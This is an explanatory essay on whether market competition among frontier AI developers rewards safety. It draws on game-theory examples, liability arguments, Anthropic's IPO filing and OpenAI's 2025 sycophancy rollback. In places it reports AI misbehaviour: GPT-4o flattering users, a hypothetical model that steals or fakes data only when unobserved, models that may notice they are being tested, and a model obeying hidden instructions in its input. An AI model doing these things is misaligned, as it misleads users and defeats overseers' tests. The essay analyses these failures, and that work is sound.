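# Would competition among AI developers to keep people alive favour safety over capability and speed?

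## What the question asks

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, staff, investors' money, computing power and the technical lead. Some people expect this to make AI safer, because customers would avoid a company whose products kill people. Others expect it to make AI more dangerous, because testing takes time and a rival can use that time to get ahead. The question is whether competition meant to reward keeping people alive would reliably lead these companies to invest in safety, or whether the pressure to be first would be stronger.

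### The competitors and their two prizes

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In December 2026 three American companies lead: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. Commentators disagree about their order. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, put Anthropic and Google in front, largely because OpenAI has no comparable way to raise money. Eight days earlier, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI and rated their best models equal. Meta and SpaceX also build large models but have less influence in the market. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI also compete.

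Leads among AI developers do not last long. OpenAI started the boom with ChatGPT in 2022, and by 2025 its annual revenue had reached $13 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. Then coding agents, programs that write software with little supervision, became the biggest source of business. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion, by Pejic's figures, though the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. OpenAI has been cutting prices to win back business customers. Much of the money goes into computing power for the next round of competition. Parekh put Anthropic's commitments at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion.

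Besides the commercial prize for selling products that people want, there is a strategic prize for reaching very powerful AI first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind the strategic prize before criticising it. An AI system that matched the most competent humans at every mental task could do most work and speed up science, and its owner might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. One possible route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors (Fortune, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus that Anthropic published before it sold shares to the public, thezvi reads the company's plan as depending on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus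 that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this.

People easily confuse the two prizes, since releasing a better model sooner helps with both. But a company that lives by selling products needs its customers to come back, which gives them influence over it. They may have no such influence over a company's pursuit of the strategic prize. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) pointed out that if AI advances in sudden leaps, a system that puts its owner years ahead has a value largely separate from market feedback. A developer pursuing that value could rationally take risks that would be bad business for the maker of an ordinary product.

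Nobody knows how large the strategic prize is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would bring domination. Domination might require a very wide lead, and rivals could narrow the lead by stealing the model or by training their own models on its outputs. Askell and colleagues thought that AI development might be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and noted that latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers. OpenAI's loss of its revenue lead fits that pattern, but it is weak evidence about the strategic prize. A developer's behaviour depends on what its leaders believe they could win.

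Companies also care about more than prizes. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. The directors still decide how much weight to give each. Askell and colleagues did not find it plausible that companies seek only profit, but they mostly assumed so in order to analyse a worst case.

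### Three things called safety

Most buyers use "safety" to mean product safety, which is preventing failures that harm the customer, such as a coding agent wiping the customer's database. Protection against misuse covers cases where the model works as its makers built it, but someone uses it to harm a third party, for example by getting its help with a computer virus or a pathogen.

Another category is catastrophe, meaning harm that kills very many people or ends human control, whichever developer causes it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set the threshold at 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, while Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, set it at effects on roughly a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. A catastrophe could begin with misuse, such as an engineered pandemic, so the categories overlap. It could also begin with the AI itself. Anthropic warned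 investors that highly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, presented that warning alongside chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

Who gets hurt and how they can respond matter most for a question about competition. A disappointed customer can switch to a rival, and the victim of a cyberattack can at least sue or complain to a legislator. Most victims of a catastrophe would not have been customers of the company responsible, and there might be no survivors to respond.

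A contest to keep people alive would favour safety over speed only if it counted the lives that developers put at risk as well as the lives they save. AI might save many lives by helping to cure diseases, so a contest that rewarded only lives saved would favour whoever found the cures soonest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list getting such benefits earlier among the arguments that people give for racing, and a developer could sincerely cite patients as its reason to hurry.

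### What the firm loses and what the world loses

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Askell and colleagues used the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car. Unless the law or the market makes a company pay for harm to pedestrians, the company has too little reason to prevent that harm.

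The safety cost of prevention is the speed, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer. AI researchers also call it the alignment tax. It includes the testing itself, the delay while testing goes on, and the income from products that the developer decides not to build. How much it matters depends on the contest, a competition in which each party's chance of a prize depends on its own effort and its rivals' efforts. A month of delay therefore reduces a developer's chance more when a rival is close.

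In an invented example, two firms compete for a prize worth 100. By skipping some tests, one firm can raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points, but this also raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. In a catastrophe, the firm would lose 100 and the world would lose 100,000.

- The firm gains 0.10 × 100 = 10.
- The firm expects to lose 0.01 × 100 = 1.
- The world expects to lose 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000.

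The firm gains 9 by going faster, so it will do so if it cares only about its own payoff. The world loses 1,000 and gets almost nothing in return, because the firm's extra ten points come from its rival's chances.

The gap would remain even if the numbers were quite different. With a gain of 10 and a possible loss of 100, the firm would accept up to ten percentage points of added risk. The world, even if it counted the firm's 10 as its own gain, should refuse anything above a hundredth of a percentage point. Risks within this thousandfold range would benefit the firm but leave everyone else worse off.

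A court may be unable to close the gap by making the firm pay. In this example, the firm would hold back only if it faced a loss of more than 1,000, and a court cannot collect that much if the firm has only 100. Insurance has a similar limit. Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported. Even without a court, the firm might hold back because the people who run it would also face the catastrophe, and they may value their own survival at far more than 100.

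### When the rival can choose as well

Now both firms choose whether to skip the tests, each starting with an even chance of the prize. If both skip them, the ten-point advantages cancel out but the added risks remain. The table gives one firm's expected result under two assumptions about the danger. With a small risk, each firm that skips the tests adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. With a large risk, the first firm to skip them adds fifteen points, and the second adds only two more because most of the danger is already there.

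| This firm | Its rival | Small risk | Large risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50 | 50 |
| Fast | Careful | 59 | 45 |
| Careful | Fast | 39 | 25 |
| Fast | Fast | 48 | 33 |

In the small-risk case, a firm whose rival is careful gets 59 by going fast and 50 by being careful. If the rival goes fast, the firm gets 48 by going fast and 39 by being careful. Each firm does better by cutting safety whatever its rival does, so both cut it and get 48 each, when they could have had 50 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone, is for both firms to go fast.

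With the large risk, a firm does better by being careful if it is sure its rival will be careful too (50 against 45), and by going fast if it expects its rival to go fast (33 against 25). This is a coordination game known as a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. It has two equilibria, one in which both firms are careful and one in which both are reckless. In this game, inspections that let each firm see what the other is doing could be enough to keep both careful, because neither wants to cheat on a rival that keeps its word. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each firm gains by breaking its promise even when it trusts the other completely, so somebody has to change the payoffs. Repeated dealings make cooperation easier, as Askell and colleagues noted, because a firm that cheats can expect retaliation later.

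Researchers disagree about which game AI developers are playing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that a race between states to build superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. An online essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, gives a rule for telling the games apart. If disaster is as bad as victory is good, building alone stays attractive until the chance of disaster reaches 50%. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and at ninety-nine times it is 1%. The rule assumes that only the winner's system can cause the disaster, so a second racer adds no danger.

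Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more cautious here. They lower the payoff from mutual racing to account for its dangers, but the payoffs in their table are still ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. Their case against racing relies instead on how one side's choice affects what the other side does next.

Two players in an AI race sometimes lose nothing by both taking risks. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose the safe option have an expected payoff of 59 each. Two who always choose the unsafe option expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so they do worse than the safe pair only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. Below that level the players face no dilemma, although outsiders who shared the risk would have good reason to object.

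### What "reliably" demands

Competition sometimes rewards restraint. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and within days its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. One such reward does not settle the question, because the Defense Department also cut its use of Claude, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

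For competition to favour safety reliably, every developer that matters has to be careful. If four firms out of five hold back and the fifth skips its tests, the expected loss in the example above is still 1,000 lives. Companies face a similar commercial risk from one another. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident with any frontier AI could damage its business, even if its own models were not to blame, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

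The care also has to last when a rival is close and safety requires large sacrifices. Askell and colleagues expected the problem to be worst among close frontrunners, so a company's thorough testing while it is comfortably ahead is weak evidence that it would stay careful in a close race. The care must also cover the harms that matter most. Fewer bugs in customers' software would be poor evidence that developers can avoid a catastrophe, because they cannot learn to do that by causing one and then improving.

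Askell and colleagues' definition of responsible development is a workable standard here, and it doesn't require zero risk. Development is responsible if most people would consider the risks tolerable, given how severe the harm could be, and would also accept the amount of evidence behind the risk estimates.

### Four answers

One view is that the market already rewards safety, because customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and a disaster would ruin the company that caused it. Another, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", is that one careful leader makes its rivals more careful, because they do not want to look worse to staff, customers or the public. Pessimists answer that the race to be first lowers safety, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it would take time and resources away from safety research. A fourth view is that competition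 can serve safety only under rules that bind every competitor at once. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute holds this view, and told Axios that companies should have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

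## The view that customers, courts and self-interest make developers careful

Most companies that make dangerous products take some care over safety, because they lose customers and money when accidents happen. People who expect the same of AI developers think competition helps make them careful, since customers can punish a careless developer by switching to a rival.

The economist Robin Hanson makes this argument in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). He expects AI to improve through many small advances, as most technologies have, so several suppliers of similar ability will compete in each market. He argues that they will test and monitor their systems closely because testing is cheap and they are liable for the harm their products do. If a system acts against its makers' wishes, the makers and their customers suffer most of the harm, so both have reason to look for faults.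 Hanson compares the worst failures to military coups, or to managers stealing from a firm's owners, which are bad but usually leave the rest of the world unharmed. He concedes that firms sometimes pollute, or cheat customers in ways the customers cannot see, but he thinks this is rare.

For failures that might hurt outsiders more than the company, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require companies to carry insurance. An insurer that pays for accidents has reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. *Foom Liability*, an essay on one of his proposals, suggests cover of $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious laboratories. Some legal scholars think that the general tools of the common law are already adequate for new technology, and that special statutes mostly protect established companies. Without liability, users bear the losses. *How Should AI Liability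 Work?* gives the example of a small business whose AI system follows hostile instructions hidden in its input, which the owner could not have foreseen.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, also expect market forces to be the main reason developers keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth buying. Their best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse results and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused much of the difference in success. But Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator took away its licence, rather than because of customers' choices.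 Narayanan and Kapoor also want safety regulation to fill the gaps that markets leave.

### Safety work that improves the product

The commercial argument is strongest where the same improvement makes a product both safer and more useful. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use feedback on its answers to train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor say this later training, a form of alignment work, helped make language models fit to sell. Similarly, a coding agent that makes only the database changes its user asked for is safer and worth more than one that makes other changes too.

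Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has built a business case on the argument that companies want models they can control and understand, and that the world needs the same qualities to avoid disaster. He also told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that a company that depends on consumers' attention has a reason to make its products addictive, whereas business customers pay for reliability.

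Leopold Aschenbrenner took the argument further in *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023). He expected that as AI systems approached human ability, the public, governments and company boards would become frightened and demand convincing evidence of safety before anyone could deploy them. Existing training methods depend on people checking a model's work, and people cannot check 100,000 lines of code they do not understand. A company that solved this problem could sell its systems while its rivals waited for permission, so even a developer that cared only about winning should spend far more on alignment. The argument holds even if buyers don't fear extinction, since few businesses would install a model that might break the law on their behalf. Aschenbrenner also thought a solution would be extremely valuable even if unproven systems were blocked in only half of the plausible futures.

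His prediction depends on how much danger people will tolerate. He doubted that a company could deploy a system that people widely believed had a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Amodei thinks the chance that AI as a whole will do so is at least that high, yet his company, Anthropic, has plenty of customers. The comparison is loose, because Amodei's estimate is not for any model that Anthropic sells. Still, customers have not made proof of safety a condition of buying. A more capable system or a bad accident could change that.

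Other safety work reduces performance, delays releases or loses sales. Askell and colleagues gave as examples a speed limit on a self-driving car and a decision not to build a profitable facial recognition system. Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might let less careful rivals improve their models faster, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If testing delayed its next model by several months, the company would be selling models older than the ones that now bring in most of its revenue.

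Developers will pay for the safety work that helps them compete, as they would for any other improvement. It is uncertain whether they will pay for the rest, so the market view works for catastrophes only if the rest is small or unimportant.

### The argument from self-preservation

The people who run AI companies could not escape a catastrophe that killed everyone, or profit from it. This gives them a motive to be careful that the makers of cigarettes or leaded petrol never had. Askell and colleagues similarly argued that if a disaster harms a company and its customers as well as everybody else, the company has some reason to take the harm into account, though perhaps not enough.

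The economist James Miller, who wrote a free-market textbook, nonetheless argues in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* that self-interest fails to make AI developers careful. An employee who believes that AI will probably kill everyone gains little safety by resigning, because the company will hire a replacement. A firm that slows down expects another to overtake it. Everyone involved could see the danger and be willing to give up a lot of money to reduce it, yet still keep going. A reader replied that this is a better excuse for employees than for chief executives, who can move their company's money and staff out of capability research and presumably would if they believed in the danger and wanted to live.

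The reply is good, but an executive's fear of death may do little to restrain him even without rivals. Suppose a founder would give up $20 billion to avoid certain death, and values smaller risks in proportion. He would then accept one extra percentage point of risk for $200 million. If he owns 1% of a company worth $1 trillion, a 2% rise in its value would earn him that much. If everyone in a world of eight billion people faces the same added risk, the expected toll is 80 million deaths. These numbers are invented, and many people would refuse such a gamble at any price. The example shows only that someone can value his own life highly and still accept a risk that would be terrible for everyone else.

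How much self-interest restrains developers also depends on what they believe. It won't restrain a founder who puts the danger at one in a million, and competition may put such founders in the lead because worry doesn't slow them down. A founder who thinks a rival will build the same system anyway counts only the risk their own company adds, so their restraint depends on what they expect other developers to do.

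### What the ordinary incentives need

Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, accepted most of the economics behind the market view. In other industries, market forces, liability law and regulation give companies incentives to make safe products. If buyers and sellers both know how dangerous a product is, buyers refuse it or pay less for it. A company that releases it anyway damages its reputation and risks lawsuits and stricter rules. Drug companies, like AI developers, gain from launching early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety, because courts, regulators and customers make them bear much of the cost of their failures.

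They expected each of these incentives to be weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, just as they cannot judge the safety of aviation software. The developer may not know either, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input, so an overconfident company may spend too little on safety without realising it. Many of the people at risk are not buyers. For example, when a court uses software to predict who will commit another crime, a biased prediction harms the accused rather than the court that bought the software. Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules may be able to move to another.

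These objections suggest that the market view holds only when the harm falls on the buyer, the buyer can see the danger, and the harm is small enough for the company to compensate the victims and learn from its mistake. The table applies these conditions to a faulty household robot, a chatbot that flatters its users, and a model that misbehaves only when nobody is watching.

| Product | Harm falls on the buyer | Buyer can see the danger | Small enough to compensate and learn from |
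|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty household robot | Mostly | Yes, after the first accidents | Yes |
| Flattering chatbot | Mostly | Only when it is extreme | Usually |
| Model that misbehaves unobserved | Not necessarily | No | Perhaps not |

### The household robot

AISafety.info's *Can't we limit damage from AI systems* describes a robot that malfunctions and stabs its owner when asked to put a knife in the dishwasher. The owner, or the surviving family, can sue the manufacturer and buy a different brand next time, and over the years manufacturers learn to prevent such malfunctions. Others learn of the danger only because the first victims are hurt or killed, as happened with cars and aircraft. But the cause is obvious, the manufacturer can afford the damages, and a rival with a better safety record can advertise it.

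Hanson's argument fits this case well, and probably most AI products on sale today. AISafety.info adds that it works only while AI systems stay within the legal order. Customers can't protect themselves by switching to another product after an AI system has dismantled the courts and the army. Hanson does not expect that to happen, because he expects steady progress with no developer or system far ahead of the others. AISafety.info considers sudden advances possible, and suggests that even steady progress might reach a point where many AI systems could act together to take power from people. The disagreement is largely about whether the history of farming and industry is a good guide to AI.

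### The flattering chatbot

In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, made it much more sycophantic, or eager to please. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that this could affect users' mental health and encourage emotional dependence and risky behaviour.

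OpenAI's account of the cause is a problem for the market view. ChatGPT's users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI had added these ratings to the signals it used to reward the model during training. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that adding the ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the launch, it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users (an A/B test). The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for flattery. OpenAI launched the model because the users' reactions were good.

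OpenAI responded quickly. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday, then monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to test for flattery before future releases, and to treat behavioural faults as a reason to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

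Pressure from users therefore helped to produce a fix within a week, without a court order or a new law. But the fix was incomplete. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company had not run the right tests. He ran his own after the rollback, called the results "extremely weird" and concluded that the industry was a long way from making AI behave. Researchers later held 56 conversations of twenty turns each with GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5. In the ordinary chat window, GPT-5 flattered users less and reinforced fewer delusions. The results were very different through the programming interface, which developers usually use for automated tests, so a company could improve its test scores without learning how its product behaves with customers.

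Flattery meets the conditions only in part. It mostly harms the user, though a family may suffer when someone acts on bad advice. The flattery in April was too crude to miss, but milder flattery is pleasant, and a user whose bad business plan was praised may never connect its later failure with the chatbot. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows AI's risks, warned Fortune (2025) that people might make important decisions based on advice whose real purpose was to make them feel good. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy partly as exploiting the quirks of human judges to look better without being better. If buyers are the judges, competition for their approval can make sycophancy worse.

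Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same weakness in social media. People can usually trace a car crash to the car, but they find it hard to establish whether a recommendation system has harmed its users. TikTok's success also pushed its competitors to rely more on such systems. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that some uses of AI would resemble transport and others social media.

### The model that behaves well when watched

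Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* that hidden faults are harder for a market to correct, and that trying to correct them may make them more dangerous. In his story, companies start with simple customer-service systems that insult people, invent facts or give illegal advice. This is bad for business, so the companies recreate the situations that caused the bad behaviour and train the systems to stop. Complaints fall, and observers conclude that the market has taken care of safety.

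Later systems are more capable and pursue longer tasks. A system told to make money might steal some, and a research system might fake its data to win approval. The companies respond as before, by punishing the misbehaviour they catch. This training rewards honesty, but it rewards avoiding detection just as much. A system might learn to stop stealing, or to steal only when nobody will find out, and recorded incidents would fall in either case. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who appeared clean because he hid his doping so well.

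Good behaviour under supervision may also be a poor guide to what a system would do once it had real power. Karnofsky compares this to King Lear, who had to judge his daughters before he gave them his kingdom.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophe of this kind speculative. They treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. They say developers have advantages that a cheated customer doesn't, such as being able to examine the inside of the model. They also expect that a system will have to work reliably in minor jobs before anyone gives it important ones. Hanson says that people also behave badly when they can get away with it, and that organisations respond by testing them in unusual situations and watching them more closely when circumstances change.

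These answers are reasonable if tests can distinguish a well-behaved system from one that hides its faults. Anthropic is not sure that its own tests can. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* reported that the company said its models' possible awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", and that it warned dangerous abilities might stay undiscovered until after release. This is evidence that one of the best-informed sellers in the market cannot fully check what it is selling. It isn't evidence that Claude hides dangerous aims, because a prospectus is a legal document that lists everything that might go wrong.

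Buyers know even less about hidden faults. A developer that trains away only the visible faults can show customers results as good as those of a developer that spends a year searching for hidden ones. The search delays the product and raises costs. Unless an outsider can verify the difference, customers have no reason to pay for it, and competition will favour the cheaper approach. Customers can even mistake visible safety for the hidden kind, because a polite and obliging model looks trustworthy.

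The remaining conditions may fail as well. A hidden fault in a system that many companies rely on could hurt millions of people who never bought it. If the disaster were large enough, no court could compensate them, and after an extinction nobody would be alive to sue. Hanson replies that for every extreme disaster there would probably be many near misses, in which a system tried to do something terrible and failed, and their victims could sue. This is a serious point, and developers may already be learning from small incidents. But a near miss is useful only if somebody notices it and traces it to its cause, and Karnofsky fears systems whose attempts nobody would notice.

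### Whether competition does harm only through outsiders

Economists who like markets sometimes accept that competition will make AI less safe, but blame only the harm to third parties (externalities). Parents pay more for safe baby products, and car makers advertise their crash ratings. When competition produces an unsafe product, the reason is often that buyers did not want to pay for a safer one. Only about 2% of Ford's customers bought seat belts when the company offered them as a $27 option. On this view, the safety of advanced AI would not be a large problem if it threatened only its developers and their customers.

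People who study races reply that competitors also take too many risks with their own lives and money. A change to the example of the two firms competing for a prize worth 100 shows this. Each firm starts with an even chance of winning, and skipping tests still moves ten percentage points of that chance from the careful firm to the fast one and adds one percentage point of danger. But now the danger falls only on the firm that skips the tests.

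- If its rival is careful, a firm expects 60 − 1 = 59 by going fast and 50 by being careful.
- If its rival goes fast, it expects 50 − 1 = 49 by going fast and 40 by being careful.

Both firms go fast and end up with 49 each, although both could have had 50. No customer or bystander is in danger, but competition has still reduced safety because each firm gains by taking away part of the other's chance. A firm that is far ahead or hopelessly behind is less tempted to go fast, because it gains little from a small increase in speed.

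The two firms lose 2 points between them by racing. When the same risk falls on the world, which could lose 100,000, two fast firms cause an expected loss of 2,000. Externalities are not needed to explain why competitors cut safety, but they are most of the reason anyone else should worry. They also limit what better information can do, since a buyer who fully understands a danger to strangers may still choose the cheaper product.

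### Evidence on who pays for safety

The best evidence that buyers pay for safety comes from Anthropic's sales to businesses. Kahn reported in December 2025 that the company had more than 300,000 business customers, and that the number on course to spend over $100,000 a year had risen sevenfold in a year. An executive at the business software company Salesforce told him that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. A Menlo Ventures survey put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third, against 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google.

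Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputed the figures. More importantly, market share does not show why customers bought. Kahn concluded that Claude was winning largely because it did better at the tasks businesses cared about, especially coding. Figma, a design software company, chose Claude for the quality of its code, and Microsoft used it for spreadsheets and presentations. Showing that safety attracts customers would require comparing buyers' choices between models of similar ability and price. The Salesforce story comes closest to showing this, but it concerns security, which protects the customer.

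Later figures suggest that many buyers care a lot about price. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, models that anyone can download handled 13% of text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August, according to Yeni Safak. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers seem to use cheap models for much of their work and pay extra for the best ones, but this is little evidence of how they view the risk of catastrophe.

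The evidence on investors is thinner. Anthropic warned them that a failure to manage safety would damage its brand and finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* listed ways such a failure would hurt shareholders, including lawsuits, stricter regulation and lost trust among business customers. It also advised them to watch whether stronger safeguards might delay products. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because the company has a legal duty to consider the public as well as its owners. These forecasts don't measure what investors did. When Anthropic's expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in October, Yeni Safak attributed the fall to slower growth and price competition.

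Share prices would be an imprecise incentive for safety even with better data. An accident at one developer could damage them all, so a careful company's shares might fall after a rival's mistake. This gives developers an interest in one another's safety, but it also means that none of them gets the full benefit of its own precautions.

Insurance premiums could in principle provide the clearest test of this view, because careless developers should pay more. There is little public information on what frontier developers pay, or on whether careful ones pay less. Premiums would also be a limited test, because an insurer's losses stop at the policy's maximum payout. An insurer therefore has good reason to ask about leaked customer records and faulty agents, but much less reason to charge more for a risk of human extinction than for a risk of a very large disaster.

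## The view that one careful leader makes its rivals more careful

Customers and insurers give developers little reason to guard against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. Dario Amodei thinks a careful company can give its rivals part of the missing incentive, because they will not want to look worse. This race to the top was part of his case for founding Anthropic.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that Anthropic should show that responsible practices are possible and use "market-like forces" to spread them, which could lower the risk from the whole industry's models as well as its own. He did not mean that Anthropic should hurry to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. That strategy protects people only if the company finishes first, whereas setting an example can work even if it doesn't, as long as its rivals copy it.

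Anthropic sometimes mixes the two ideas. Amodei wrote in the same essay that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, which is a reason to win. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it also argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers might take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund found this concern about falling behind reasonable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI.

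### How an example is supposed to spread

The simplest way for a careful developer to influence its rivals is to publish its research. Anthropic works on interpretability, which means looking inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said the company paid for this work for about four years when it had no commercial value, and published all of it so that others could benefit. A rival that would never have paid for the research may still use the results.

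Better safety techniques can also encourage developers to go faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three developers that divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In his main scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure he took from a forecasting group's worked example. He then made safety research 25% more productive for everyone. If the developers kept their old speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But each month of delay now prevents less harm, so they speed up and the risk falls only to 66%, which still preserves most of the benefit.

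Recruitment is the route Amodei describes in most detail. Many people joined Anthropic because they liked a particular practice of the company. When such a candidate accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He reports that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

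This is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise X to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters. Amodei also hears mainly from people who chose his company. A researcher who joins a rival because it moves faster or pays more sends the opposite message. The pressure is also weak on a company that hires from a different pool of people.

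Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The evidence on customers is mixed. Anthropic's refusal to allow some military uses of its models brought it many new app users but also gave OpenAI an opportunity with the Defense Department.

The last way a careful leader could influence its rivals is through public pressure. Anthropic now promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, describing what its models can do, what protections they have and how much risk remains. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the story about hidden faults in AI systems, joined Anthropic full-time in 2025 and led the work on this policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, conceded that nothing in the policy forces a report to be good. He expects outsiders to compare companies' reports, so a good one from Anthropic would put pressure on the others. The amount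 of pressure depends on how worried people are about AI.

Mowshowitz has learned a lot from these reports, some of it embarrassing to the companies. But he doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a company to game. Even an honest report can leave its readers unsure what to do. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a review of its own policy that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and by the time slower laboratory studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that such evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act, but concluded that it mostly had not.

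### What the argument assumes

For a safety practice to spread in this way, four things have to be true:

1. Rivals, and the people whose opinion they care about, can see the practice.
2. Some of those people reward it.
3. Rivals can copy it without losing much speed or money.
4. The copy keeps what made the original safe.

Filters against biological weapons come close to meeting all four conditions. Anthropic runs programs called classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Outsiders can see that the filters exist and test them by trying to get past them. Few customers or officials would object to a company refusing to help with a bioweapon. Anthropic reports that the cost was reasonable and that some other companies have built similar filters.

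Even here, a rival has to copy more than the software. Karnofsky describes work across many departments, such as dealing with customers the filter blocks by mistake, deciding who deserves an exemption, and making sure partners who resell the model run the same checks. A company could install a filter and neglect the rest, but outside testers would have a fair chance of noticing.

Training methods that make a model both safer and more useful also spread easily, but developers already have a commercial reason to adopt them, so a careful leader has less influence on whether they do.

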